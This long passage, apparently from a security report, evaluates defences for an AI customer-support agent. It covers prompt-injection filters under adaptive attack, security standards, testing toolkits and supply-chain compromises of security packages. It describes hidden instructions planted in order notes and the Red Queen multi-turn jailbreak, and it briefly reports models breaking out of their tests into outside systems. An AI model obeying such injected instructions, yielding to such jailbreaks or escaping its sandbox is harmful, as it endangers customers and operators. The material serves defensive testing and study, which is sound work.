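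Attackers can improve their attacks even if they learn only whether each attempt worked. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise attacks using this feedback, then tested ten defences on several AI models. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded. PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier also cut the useful work agents completed by between a quarter and a half.

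Permission limits held up better. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall because it relies on where an instruction came from, which rewording does not change. It also caused the largest loss of useful work on four of the five models. Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, but some attacks still got through.

The user's wording also mattered. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of tasks when the user specified exactly what to do, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow instructions in a document. Staff would therefore be safer asking the assistant to "summarise the notes on this order" than to "do whatever the notes say".

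Part of the protection in these tests came from the models themselves. Fixed attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no added defence. A low attack success rate on a newer model may therefore be weak evidence that the guardrail around it works.

There is still less evidence for permission limits than against filters. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, tested Progent with a small open-weight model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They acknowledge that this last attack may have been weak, since its milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

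Permission limits also do not prevent some harms. An attacker's order note could make the assistant tell a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe, without any tool call breaking a rule. An output filter might catch this advice, but only if it can detect that the advice is false. Some systems ask a person to approve any action that depends on untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who receive too many of these requests may start approving them without reading them.

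## What does deployment guidance tell operators to do?

A company that has chosen filters and permission limits for its support assistant still has to configure them, keep them working and show an auditor that they work. Governments, standards bodies and technology companies publish free guidance on how to do this. They agree on most of the advice, but much of it is too general to test until the company using it adds its own details.

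### Who publishes the guidance and whom it binds

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide to threats against AI systems and ways to counter them. Its chapter on testing includes the advice to send an excessive refund request straight to the payment system. Google launched its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in 2023. SAIF includes a primer on secure development, which explains how risks arise as developers gather data, train a model and build an application around it.

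In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint security advice for organisations that deploy AI systems developed by others. The advice recommends running models in isolated containers or virtual machines and tightly restricting access to the weights. It came out before tool-using agents were common, so a company whose assistant issues refunds also needs newer guidance.

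The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and has 13 principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025, EN 304 223) keeps the 13 principles and nearly all of the wording. The UK government promises on its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) page to update the code to match ETSI's work, but the page shows no change since January 2025. The company should therefore work from the ETSI version.

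National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, but companies have no duty to adopt it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to support the cybersecurity rules in the EU's AI Act, but the Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related directive or regulation. A separate European standard, prEN 18282, may matter more for legal compliance. iTeh's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) links it to EU legislation and shows that it was still a draft in July.

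Voluntary guidance can become binding through a contract. The AI Standards Hub suggests that organisations refer to EN 304 223 in their procurement and supplier requirements. If a large retailer bought the support assistant on those terms, the company selling it would have to follow the standard or break the contract.

NIST's guidance is the least finished. NIST is writing control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. It originally aimed to publish a first draft for public comment in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In a later outline, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed only a concept paper and that outline. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive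 order requires US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The volume on generative AI, which the support assistant would need, comes later in the series.

| Guidance | Latest version | Main audience | Is the company obliged to follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Web guide, with an undated testing chapter | People who build and test AI systems | No |
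| Google's SAIF | Launched in 2023, with an undated primer | Security staff and AI developers | No |
| NSA and CISA advice | April 2024 | Organisations that run other developers' AI systems | No |
| UK government code | January 2025 | Developers, operators and those who control the data | No |
| ETSI standard | December 2025 | Same as the UK code | Only if a contract or another rule requires it |
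| NIST overlays | Outline from January 2026 | Organisations that use or develop AI | No |

### The same advice at different levels of detail

Across the guidance, the core advice is that operators should know what assets they have, limit who and what can reach them, isolate the machines that run the model, install security updates, keep logs, prepare for incidents and dispose of old systems safely.

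This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the publishers borrow from one another. ETSI cites the OWASP AI Exchange under 10 of its 13 principles and Google's framework under three. The UK government hired a co-lead of another OWASP project to write its implementation guide. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI standard to the UK code and to earlier guidelines from British and American agencies.

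Publishers of deployment guidance differ in how precisely they describe each task. On permissions, for example, ETSI requires that an AI system have only the access it needs to other systems, and that somebody assess the risk. Google advises that a training job have access only to the data it needs. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, live models and monitoring agents separate identities, and limiting each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources.

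Many assistants search an index, a copy of the company's documents arranged for fast searching, which may not keep the original access restrictions. OWASP therefore advises testers to try one customer's credentials on another customer's records in both the database and the index. It also advises them to delete or restrict a document at its source and check that it disappears from the index and any temporary copies. A company that followed only ETSI's wording could restrict the customer database but overlook the index.

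The publishers also divide responsibility differently. ETSI defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model, a system operator as anyone who deploys or maintains one, and a data custodian as anyone who controls the data's permissions and integrity. The company with the support assistant is all three because it fine-tuned the model on its own customer records, so it cannot leave the developer's duties to whoever published the base model. Those duties include keeping non-public training data out of the live environment, so a copy of the fine-tuning records left on the chat server would violate the standard.

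Some differences affect what a company could leave out:

- **Logs.** ETSI requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs. A company could comply without ever looking at them.
- **Recovery.** ETSI requires a recovery plan for attacks on AI, but only recommends making sure that staff can restore a version known to be good.
- **Isolation.** ETSI explicitly requires separate environments for development and fine-tuning. The NSA and CISA advice is clearer about isolating the live model.
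- **Retirement.** ETSI gives it a principle of its own. NIST's outline covers only training, deployment and maintenance.

### A checklist for the support assistant

The table below shows the main instructions as settings for the support assistant. The figures, such as the £50 refund limit, are examples, and another company might reasonably choose others. "Partly" marks an instruction that lacks something an auditor would need, such as a deadline, and "No" marks one that is too vague to test.

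| Instruction | Testable as written? | Concrete setting | Tool that enforces it | Evidence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a comprehensive inventory (ETSI) | Partly | List every model, dataset, prompt, tool and account, with its owner and version | Release process that checks a CycloneDX file | The current list and a record of a release blocked because of a missing entry |
| Grant only necessary permissions (ETSI) | Partly | Access only to the logged-in customer's orders, and no refund above £50 | Database permissions and payment-system rules | Rejected test requests for another customer's order and a £51 refund |
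| Give each service its own identity (NIST) | Yes | Separate accounts for training, the live model and monitoring | Access-control system | An account list and login records that show no sharing |
| Isolate the model server (NSA and CISA) | Partly | Connections only to the chat application and approved tools | Container and firewall | A failed attempt to reach an outside website from the container |
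| Let users verify model files with hashes (ETSI) | Yes | Load only files with the expected publisher's signature | OpenSSF's signing tool | A record of the loader refusing a file after staff changed one byte |
| Provide and install security updates (ETSI) | Partly | Install critical fixes within seven days | Dependency-Track, with a block on overdue releases | The dates on which each fix came out and went live |
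| Test before deployment and after significant changes (ETSI, NIST) | Partly | Run the agreed attacks after any change to the model, prompt or tools | Promptfoo in the release process | Dated results, with a sample of replies that staff checked |
| Log system and user actions (ETSI) | Partly | Record messages, retrieved data, tool calls and staff approvals | Log store that the assistant can add to but not edit | A full reconstruction of one refund and a failed attempt to delete an entry |
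| Create, test and maintain an incident plan (ETSI) | Partly | Switch off refunds within five minutes, and rehearse twice a year | Switch in the payment system | A timed record of the latest rehearsal |
| Be able to restore a known good state (ETSI, recommended) | Yes | Keep offline copies of the weights, prompts and settings | Backup system | A timed restoration on an empty server |
| Delete data and settings securely at the end (ETSI) | Partly | Delete the weights, records and indexes, and cancel all credentials | Key-management service and access-control system | Deletion records and a failed login with an old password |
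| Protect confidential weights proportionately (ETSI) | No | Encrypt the weights and let only the model server request the key | Key-management service | A refused request for the key from another account |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (ETSI) | No | None until the company chooses attacks and a pass mark | None | None |

The last instruction is the most important and the hardest to use. No known defence withstands every attack on a language model, so no system would pass if the company read the instruction literally, but almost any could pass if it read it generously. The company could replace it with two narrower tests. In the first, it would send the payment system 1,000 forged refund requests above £50 and require that all of them fail, because the limit is an ordinary rule in code and a single success would mean the rule is broken. In the second, it would give the model a fixed set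 of order notes with hidden instructions and require that fewer than 1% of them lead to a forbidden tool call. The 1% threshold is a business decision about how much risk to accept. Passing the second test also gives little evidence about attackers who adapt to the defence, so the company would have to keep changing the set of notes.

Much of the evidence in the table comes from failed attempts. A rejected £51 refund, for example, shows that the limit works, whereas a written policy shows only what the company intended. OWASP advises testers to confirm that each control works in normal conditions before they attack it, so they can tell whether it failed under attack or never worked. OWASP also recommends checking that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its own logs, because an investigation would depend on them.

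The guides that accompany the code and the standard give more worked examples. ETSI's guide includes a company whose language-model chatbot talks to customers, much like the support assistant. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* suggests practical ways to meet each provision but allows others. This flexibility suits companies with unusual systems, but it also means two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same system.

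### RAID-AI: guidance on ransomware

General guidance covers each kind of attack only briefly. RAID-AI, a free online framework released in October 2026, focuses on ransomware, in which attackers typically lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. Poireault (2026), in *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus*, reports that Behnaz Karimi developed the framework over two years with Yuvaraj Govindarajulu. Both help lead OWASP's project on AI bills of materials.

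With RAID-AI, a security team rates its own organisation from zero to five on each control in a list. The general controls include recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data. The AI-specific ones cover data, tools and the running system. RAID-AI then displays the results on a dashboard, produces a report of the weakest areas and matches the controls to two voluntary US frameworks, one from NIST and one from CISA.

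Teams can use RAID-AI without exposing anything confidential because they don't have to upload documents or connect their systems, but nothing checks their answers. The support assistant's company might give itself four out of five for recovery because it backs up the customer database every night, although nobody has tried to restore the fine-tuned model. Karimi recommends that managers, engineers and AI-security specialists complete the assessment together, which might expose such a gap. The timed restoration in the checklist would be better evidence.

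Little public evidence so far shows how common ransomware attacks on AI systems are. Karimi told Poireault that they were slowly beginning to happen, citing a 2025 report of ransomware groups poisoning data and an alleged attack on the drug company Novo Nordisk in June 2026, in which hackers claimed to have stolen AI models. A company that already has good backups and a rehearsed recovery plan may gain little from RAID-AI. Karimi hopes to build a version for AI agents, which would be more relevant to an assistant that can issue refunds.

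### Is AI security mostly ordinary security?

Most items on the checklist are ordinary security measures that would suit an accounting system as well as an AI assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, argues that such measures would have prevented the most prominent AI security failures of 2026, in which models that leading developers were testing broke into outside systems. McKinney and Python (2026), in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, write that the breaches affected many third-party websites, including Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system. They blame the developers for skipping basic precautions and for monitoring the tests so poorly that they discovered most of the breaches long afterwards.

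*EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) cites stronger sandboxing and monitoring as long-established practices that could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach. It argues that any new law should close gaps in existing law and focus on risks that incidents have already demonstrated. In *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026), Tim Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, similarly recommends verified identities, least privilege, restrictions on outgoing connections, limits on how fast a system can act, and logs that people can check afterwards.

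Others argue that AI has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. ETSI (2026) calls AI a distinct cybersecurity challenge, and the UK government gave the same reason for writing a separate code. Both cite risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. A firewall cannot detect that a training record is misleading, and permission limits do not stop an assistant from giving customers false advice.

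EFF's argument is convincing for the incidents it discusses. A sandbox with no route to the internet stops a model from reaching outside systems, whatever the model is trying to do. But those incidents happened during developers' own tests, so they are weaker evidence about a public chatbot that strangers constantly try to manipulate. Some of the world's richest technology companies also neglected advice that had been available for years, so publishing it again may not be enough.

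NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page states that organisations can manage AI risks with methods similar to those for any software. NIST's outline gives a rough measure of how much of its AI guidance is new. The 11 example controls all come from NIST's existing catalogue, and five are already in the set it recommends for ordinary systems of moderate importance. NIST did not change the requirement in any of the 11, but it specified how often to scan for vulnerabilities and rewrote the explanatory notes for every control.

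This supports EFF's side, but the notes contain a lot that an ordinary security team might not know. For example, the note on the existing control against data theft now advises testing whether an attacker could plant data in a model and use it to extract other training records. The examples are also incomplete and leave out language models, and NIST has asked for suggestions for controls missing from its catalogue.

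The company with the support assistant should start with accounts, permissions, updates and logs, because NIST assumes that an organisation already has ordinary controls in place. Google's primer assumes the same of access control, network security and vulnerability management. The company would then need AI-specific work for what those measures don't cover, mainly the quality of the assistant's training data and what the assistant tells customers.

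## How is a whole toolkit evaluated, and will it stay maintained?

A company can follow the published guidance and still choose poor tools. Before it relies on a toolkit to protect the support assistant, it needs to know how well the tools work together and whether anyone will keep them up to date. Brokman and colleagues compared scanners, Young compared guardrail models, and Kellas and colleagues compared ways of loading model files, but none tested a complete toolkit.

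### What the usual measures leave out

Buyers and reviewers mainly use six measures to judge a toolkit. Each leaves out something the company needs to know:

| Measure | Typical question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How many known types of attack does the toolkit address? | How well each tool works |
| Detection and false alarms | What share of attacks does it catch, and how many harmless requests does it flag? | Attacks unlike those in the test, and what staff do after an alarm |
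| Performance under adaptive attack | How many attacks succeed when the attacker knows about the defence? | Attackers with more skill or time than the testers |
| Time and computing | How much delay and cost does each check add? | Staff time spent on installation and on reading results |
| Ease of use | How quickly can a new user run the tool correctly? | Whether the results are worth having |
| Upkeep | When did the developers last change the code? | Whether the tool still works with current models and software |

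Coverage, the number of attacks a tool can run, is the easiest measure to collect and probably the most misleading. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, counted the attacks each of 28 tools can run. Microsoft's Counterfit has 82 and AutoAttack has four, yet RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Evasion attacks made up about 89% of the total, so a tool with many attacks may include none that involve poisoned training data or model theft.

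Coverage tables have the same problem. *Promptfoo Alternatives* (Cankurt, 2026) compares nine tools and marks promptfoo, garak, PyRIT and Giskard all as "Mapped" for OWASP's ten main risks of language-model applications. But Brokman and colleagues got very different jailbreak success rates from three of those four tools when testing the same model. Counts also vary with who is counting and how. Cankurt credits garak with more than 120 probe modules in the text and more than 50 probes in the table. Such tables are useful for finding gaps in coverage, but they don't show how well a tool works.

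Ease of use affects security. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) notes that learning to write a new attack for ART is hard, and that this slows the addition of new research to the library. A tester who sets up an attack badly may also get a low success rate and conclude that the model is robust.

### Why component scores do not add up

Suppose the company puts two filters in front of the support assistant, and each misses 10% of attacks. The share of attacks that gets past both is:

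share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks in published tests, the share that gets past both depends on how much their failures overlap. If they fail independently, the second misses 10% of what the first lets through, so 1% of attacks get past both. If the second misses half of what the first lets through, 5% get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both and the second filter adds nothing. The published scores are the same in all three cases, so they can't show how well the filters work together.

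Two similar filters are unlikely to fail independently. Developers often train them on the same public collections of attacks, so they may miss the same attacks. An attacker who can keep trying will also look for wording that gets past both filters and then reuse it. A filter and a refund limit are less likely to fail together, because the limit does not depend on how the attacker words a message.

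However, even very different controls stop some of the same attacks. If 60 of 200 test attacks succeed against an unprotected assistant, a guardrail tested alone might stop 15 of the 60, and a refund limit tested alone might stop 46. Adding these scores gives 61, which is more than the 60 attacks that succeeded. If 13 attacks are counted in both scores, the two controls together stop 15 + 46 − 13 = 48, and 12 still succeed.

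In this example, the guardrail stops only two attacks that the other defenses would miss. It may still be worth keeping if those two would have revealed customers' addresses, which a refund limit cannot prevent.

Scores combine differently when one step depends on another. If a scanner finds 90% of the assistant's weaknesses and engineers repair half of those, they repair 45% of the total. A perfect scanner would raise that only to 50%, so the company would gain more by giving its engineers more time for repairs.

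The reliable way to learn how tools perform in combination is to test them together. Meta did this on a small scale with LlamaFirewall's two main filters. A test of a complete toolkit would need two copies of the support assistant, one protected and one not. Testers would attack both at every stage, from the downloaded model file to the refund, and count the harmful results. They would also send both copies the same ordinary requests to measure false alarms.

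### AVISE and the value of adapting an attack

AVISE, which Lempinen and colleagues at the University of Oulu released in April 2026, is an open-source framework for building repeatable security tests. Every test loads its settings, runs the attacks, evaluates the answers and writes a report. Researchers can add tests for new kinds of AI system, and users can run a test many times to allow for variation in a model's answers.

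The first test uses a jailbreak called Red Queen, in which the attacker pretends to want to prevent a crime. For example, someone posing as a teacher says that students may be making a fake passport and asks the model to help stop them. Over several messages, the attacker leads the model towards describing how the students would make the passport.

Lempinen and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 25 of the 560 conversations in the original Red Queen study. They ran each conversation in two ways. In one, the attacker's messages followed a fixed script. In the other, a small language model could rewrite every attacker message after the first to fit the target's latest reply. The same small model also classified whether the final answer contained harmful instructions, and the researchers checked its classifications by hand.

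The researchers labelled the attack successful in 19 of the 225 conversations that followed a fixed script (8%) and in 108 of the 225 with rewritten messages (48%). The scripted conversations often went off course because the next message did not fit the target's answer. A scanner that relies on scripted conversations could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

With rewritten messages, the automatic judge reported success rates from 8% for Qwen 3.5 35B to 84% for Ministral 3 14B. It agreed with the researchers on 92% of these conversations. On the scripted ones it agreed on only 79%, and 44 of the 60 successes it reported were false alarms. These errors were large enough to reverse the comparison for three of the nine models:

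| Model | Judge: fixed script | Judge: rewritten messages | Researchers: fixed script | Researchers: rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 20% | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 52% | 40% | 8% | 24% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 20% | 12% | 0% | 8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 84% | 28% | 84% |

Rewriting the messages made the attack more successful on the first three models, but a team that read only the judge's scores would conclude that it had weakened the attack.

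Twenty-five conversations are also too few for a precise result. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen 3.5's 8% runs from 2% to 25%, and AVISE's reports recommend at least 100 runs per attack category.

The test covers one kind of jailbreak against models with no guardrails, tools or customer data. Lempinen and colleagues acknowledge that AVISE cannot assess a system's full security until the field agrees on what counts as secure enough. AVISE could supply one good test among many for the support assistant, but not an overall score for a toolkit.

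### How long robustness tools stay active

A toolkit that performs well today may not run on next year's software. Owotogbe and colleagues studied this problem in open-source tools that test how models cope with altered or hostile inputs. They started with 11 tools from an earlier review, then screened 334 more projects on GitHub and kept 17.

They counted a tool as active if someone had changed the main copy of its code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five of the 28 tools were active, 22 were inactive and one, PromptBench, was archived, which means that its owner had made the project read-only. The active tools were:

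- ART
- SecML-Malware, for testing malware detectors
- SecML-Torch, for models built with PyTorch
- ASTRA-RL and LLMart, both for language models

Other toolkits and guides recommend several of the inactive tools. BlackIce includes CleverHans, and OpenSSF's white paper lists Foolbox and TextAttack. Popularity is also a poor sign of upkeep. CleverHans has the most GitHub stars and gained 221 of them in 2025, although its code had not changed since 2023.

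Owotogbe and colleagues stress that an inactive tool may still work and may simply be finished. AutoAttack, for example, also last changed in 2023, and it remains useful to RobustBench partly because a fixed set of attacks keeps results comparable from year to year. A scanner for language models goes out of date sooner because attackers keep finding new prompts. Any tool can also stop working when PyTorch or another library changes, and much of the maintenance work in the study dealt with such changes.

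An active project may still be slow to fix problems. ART's developers took an average of 173 days to close a reported issue, across 903 closed issues. The average for SecML-Torch was 42 days.

Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long such tools last, counting a tool as inactive on its 180th day without a change. The median time from first change to inactivity was 40.6 months, and an estimated 30% of tools stay active for five years. The calculation allows for the five tools that were still active, whose final lifespans are not yet known.

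Another passage in the same study gives a median of 34.7 months and a five-year figure of 25.5%. The two medians differ by almost exactly 180 days, probably because the lower one stops at a project's last change and the higher one includes the quiet period that followed. By either figure, a company that expects to run its support assistant for five years should plan to replace some of its testing tools.

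These estimates come from only 27 projects, excluding PromptBench. Most began at universities, where development may stop once researchers have published their paper or spent their grant. The sample does not include garak, PyRIT or promptfoo, which all have company backing, so the five-year figure may not apply to the scanners that the support assistant's company is most likely to use.

### When a tool changes owner

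Company backing has risks of its own. On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for creating and running AI agents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. In a notice dated 16 March, Promptfoo says the project has joined OpenAI and keeps its MIT licence.

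OpenAI promised to continue developing the open-source version of Promptfoo. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo added that it would keep supporting models from many providers. They put its users at more than 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month.

The main concern is independence, because OpenAI now controls which tests promptfoo includes and which problems its developers fix first. The company might use the tool to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from a competitor. Cankurt reports that some teams want a testing tool that no model provider owns. None of this shows that promptfoo's results have become biased. The code is public, so outsiders can look for unfair tests, and the licence lets them continue the project separately if OpenAI neglects it.

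So far, OpenAI seems to be relying more on promptfoo. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down its testing product, Evals, and recommended promptfoo to its users. Switching can take a lot of work because users have to recreate their tests by hand. OpenAI also advises them to check any grader they rebuild before relying on it, especially one that uses a language model.

LLM Guard is no longer maintained. Its developer, Protect AI, announced on its website that it had become part of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The last version of LLM Guard came out in May 2025. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* reports that Protect AI has since archived the code and stopped maintaining the models that the filters use. Ben's *LLM Guard Is Archived* dates the archiving to 9 July 2026. Ben's employer, Grepture, sells a competing product, but the post rightly warns that although the package still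 installs and runs, nobody will update it to fix a flaw or recognise a new kind of attack.

This leaves the model-serving list in OpenSSF's white paper without a maintained tool dedicated to filtering live traffic. Product comparisons go out of date just as quickly. In April 2026, Cankurt called LLM Guard the default open-source choice for teams that wanted to run their own filter, and Protect AI archived the project about three months later.

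### Attacks on the security tools themselves

Security tools are attractive targets because they often run where a company keeps its passwords. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, searches software for known vulnerabilities, and many companies run it automatically whenever their code changes. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes how attackers turned it into a tool for stealing credentials:

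1. In late February 2026, the attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated build system and stole an access token.
2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the break-in and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the attackers could still use.
3. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags on a component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A version tag is a label that points to a particular copy of the code, and these labels now pointed to malicious copies. The attackers also released a malicious version of Trivy itself.
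4. The team discovered the attack about three hours later, but some users remained at risk until the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions.

The malicious component collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, sent them to the attackers and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Anyone whose system was set to use a particular version tag received the malicious code without changing anything.

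The damage appears to have spread to AI software within days. LiteLLM is a package that lets an application use language models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the attack to Trivy, which the developers used to scan their code for security problems. Their investigation was still under way, so the link is likely but unconfirmed. LiteLLM later reported that neither its team nor an outside firm had found signs of tampering in the last 20 versions.

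The next tool compromised was Guardrails AI, a guardrail package. An attacker published a malicious version on 11 May, and researchers spotted it within about two hours, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026). Gurucul, citing the project's own advisory, traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub token. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. That name also appears in the Trivy malware, but Aqua Security warns that its presence there could be misleading.

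The Guardrails AI developers found no evidence that data had left through their own systems. That is only mildly reassuring, because malicious code on a user's machine can send stolen passwords straight to the attacker.

Pinning each package to an exact version would have protected many users. People who ran LiteLLM's official container image were safe because its developers had pinned the versions of everything inside it. Waiting two days before installing any new release would also have avoided the malicious LiteLLM and Guardrails AI packages. A short wait also delays genuine security fixes, but it would fit within the seven days that the support assistant's company might allow for installing critical ones.

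Neither precaution would have protected against the moved Trivy tags, which changed the code behind old version numbers. Aqua Security therefore recommends referring to such components by their full commit hash, which identifies one exact copy of the code. A signature might not have exposed the malicious Trivy release, because the attackers published it through the project's own release system.

### Tests to run before adopting a tool

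The company can learn a lot about a toolkit in a trial of a week or two, using a copy of the support assistant with invented customers and a fake payment system:

1. **Measure harm with and without the toolkit.** Send both versions the same attacks, such as hidden instructions in order notes and forged refund requests. Count the refunds paid and records revealed, whether or not an alarm went off. Include a few hundred ordinary requests and count how many fail.
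2. **Remove one tool at a time.** If the results stay the same without a particular filter, it may be duplicating another control. Check which attacks get past every tool, since these show where the company needs something different.
3. **Let somebody try to beat it.** Give an engineer who knows how the defences work a day or two to get around them. AVISE's results suggest that adapting to the assistant's replies matters more than having a long list of prompts.
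4. **Check a sample of the verdicts by hand.** Read some of the attacks that the tool counts as failures as well as those it counts as successes.
5. **Record the full cost.** Measure the delay for customers and the computing bill, and have staff note the hours they spend on installation, false alarms and repairs.
6. **Look at the project's recent history.** Owotogbe and colleagues advise checking whether the owner has archived it, whether it works with the team's current software, and whether recent changes and replies to reported problems show that someone is maintaining it. The company should repeat this check at least once a year.
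7. **Limit what the tool can reach.** Run scanners on a machine without customer data or the passwords to live systems. Use a fixed version identified by its hash, and block connections that the tool does not need.
8. **Plan for replacing it.** Keep the company's own attack examples and expected results in plain files that another scanner could use. For a guardrail, decide in advance whether the assistant should stop issuing refunds if the company has to switch the guardrail off suddenly.

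The company should also save the details of each trial with its results. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version, its settings, the software it ran on, the date and whether the project was active at the time. If an AI bill of materials lists only "ART", an auditor could not tell from it which attacks the team ran or whether anyone could repeat them.

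## Does building security in early reduce incidents in ordinary software?

A trial of a toolkit can show whether it stops particular attacks, but not whether a company that builds security into every stage has fewer incidents over the years. The argument for doing so with AI, as OpenSSF recommends across its nine stages, borrows from ordinary software, which has a much longer record. It has three steps:

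1. Developers can fix a flaw more cheaply if they find it early.
2. They therefore fix or avoid more flaws, and fewer remain at release.
3. Attackers have fewer flaws to exploit, so they cause fewer incidents.

Each step can fail separately. A team might save money by fixing flaws early but spend it on new features, or it might remove hundreds of flaws that no attacker would have used.

### Are early repairs really cheaper?

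Older studies reported that the cost of fixing a flaw could rise 100-fold over a large project, even before delivery. The usual explanation is that one wrong sentence in a specification can affect hundreds of lines of code, along with their tests and manuals. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation of this effect to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and related works. One later publication listed nine sources for it, but only Boehm's book had data from real projects, and several of the others used invented examples.

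Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged when each defect entered the project, when they removed it and how long they worked. The median times per defect were:

| Where the defect arose | Removed at first review | Removed in integration testing | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes |
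| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of the increases in the table passed the study's statistical tests. The only increase that passed, which is not in the table, was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix at the requirements review and 24 minutes in the first tests of the code.

This is strong evidence against a universal 100-fold increase but weak evidence against a smaller one. Repair times varied so much that a real doubling could have gone unnoticed. The projects were also small, with medians of six people and 61 days, and even Boehm had found a smaller increase for small projects. All the teams used the Team Software Process, which involves frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it.

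The study's main gap for security is that its records stop before delivery. After release, the developer has to prepare a patch and customers have to install it, perhaps while attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The study doesn't measure those costs, so early repair could still save a lot of money on security flaws.

### Microsoft's counts before and after

In the early 2000s, Microsoft introduced the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of compulsory security practices for its developers. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* describes two of its principles, least privilege and switching off features that few people need. Microsoft had issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000, which predated the SDL, compared with 24 afterwards. Microsoft's Michael Howard called the results encouraging but avoided conclusive claims.

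Jeff Jones, also of Microsoft, later compared Windows Vista's first year with that of Windows XP. IT Business reported that Microsoft fixed 36 flaws in Vista and left 30 known flaws unpatched, compared with 65 fixed and 54 unpatched in XP. The total fell about 45%, from 119 to 66. Microsoft credited the SDL with a similar improvement over a later version of XP, and pointed out that Vista contained more code.

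The drop is large, but the comparison has no control group. XP came out in 2001 and Vista about five years later, when researchers had different tools and perhaps different targets. Microsoft also changed many practices at once, so the totals cannot show which ones helped. The counts came from Microsoft itself, which was trying to sell Vista.

Such comparisons can easily mislead. For example, Microsoft released updates on 26 days in XP's first year and on nine in Vista's. Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* attributes the drop partly to a new monthly schedule. That schedule would have reduced the number of days even if Vista had been no safer.

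### What happened when Android changed languages

The evidence from Google's Android system is better because it concerns one main change and one type of flaw, the memory-safety flaw, which lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. The second flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader was of this type. Programmers who use C or C++ have to avoid these mistakes themselves, while languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically.

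Around 2019, the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) reports that the yearly number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Google (2024) estimated 36 for 2024, based on 27 by September. Between 2019 and 2024, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of all Android flaws, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share has since fallen below 20%. The number of memory-safety flaws fell by about 84% from 2019 to 2024, so their share did not shrink just because other flaws became more common.

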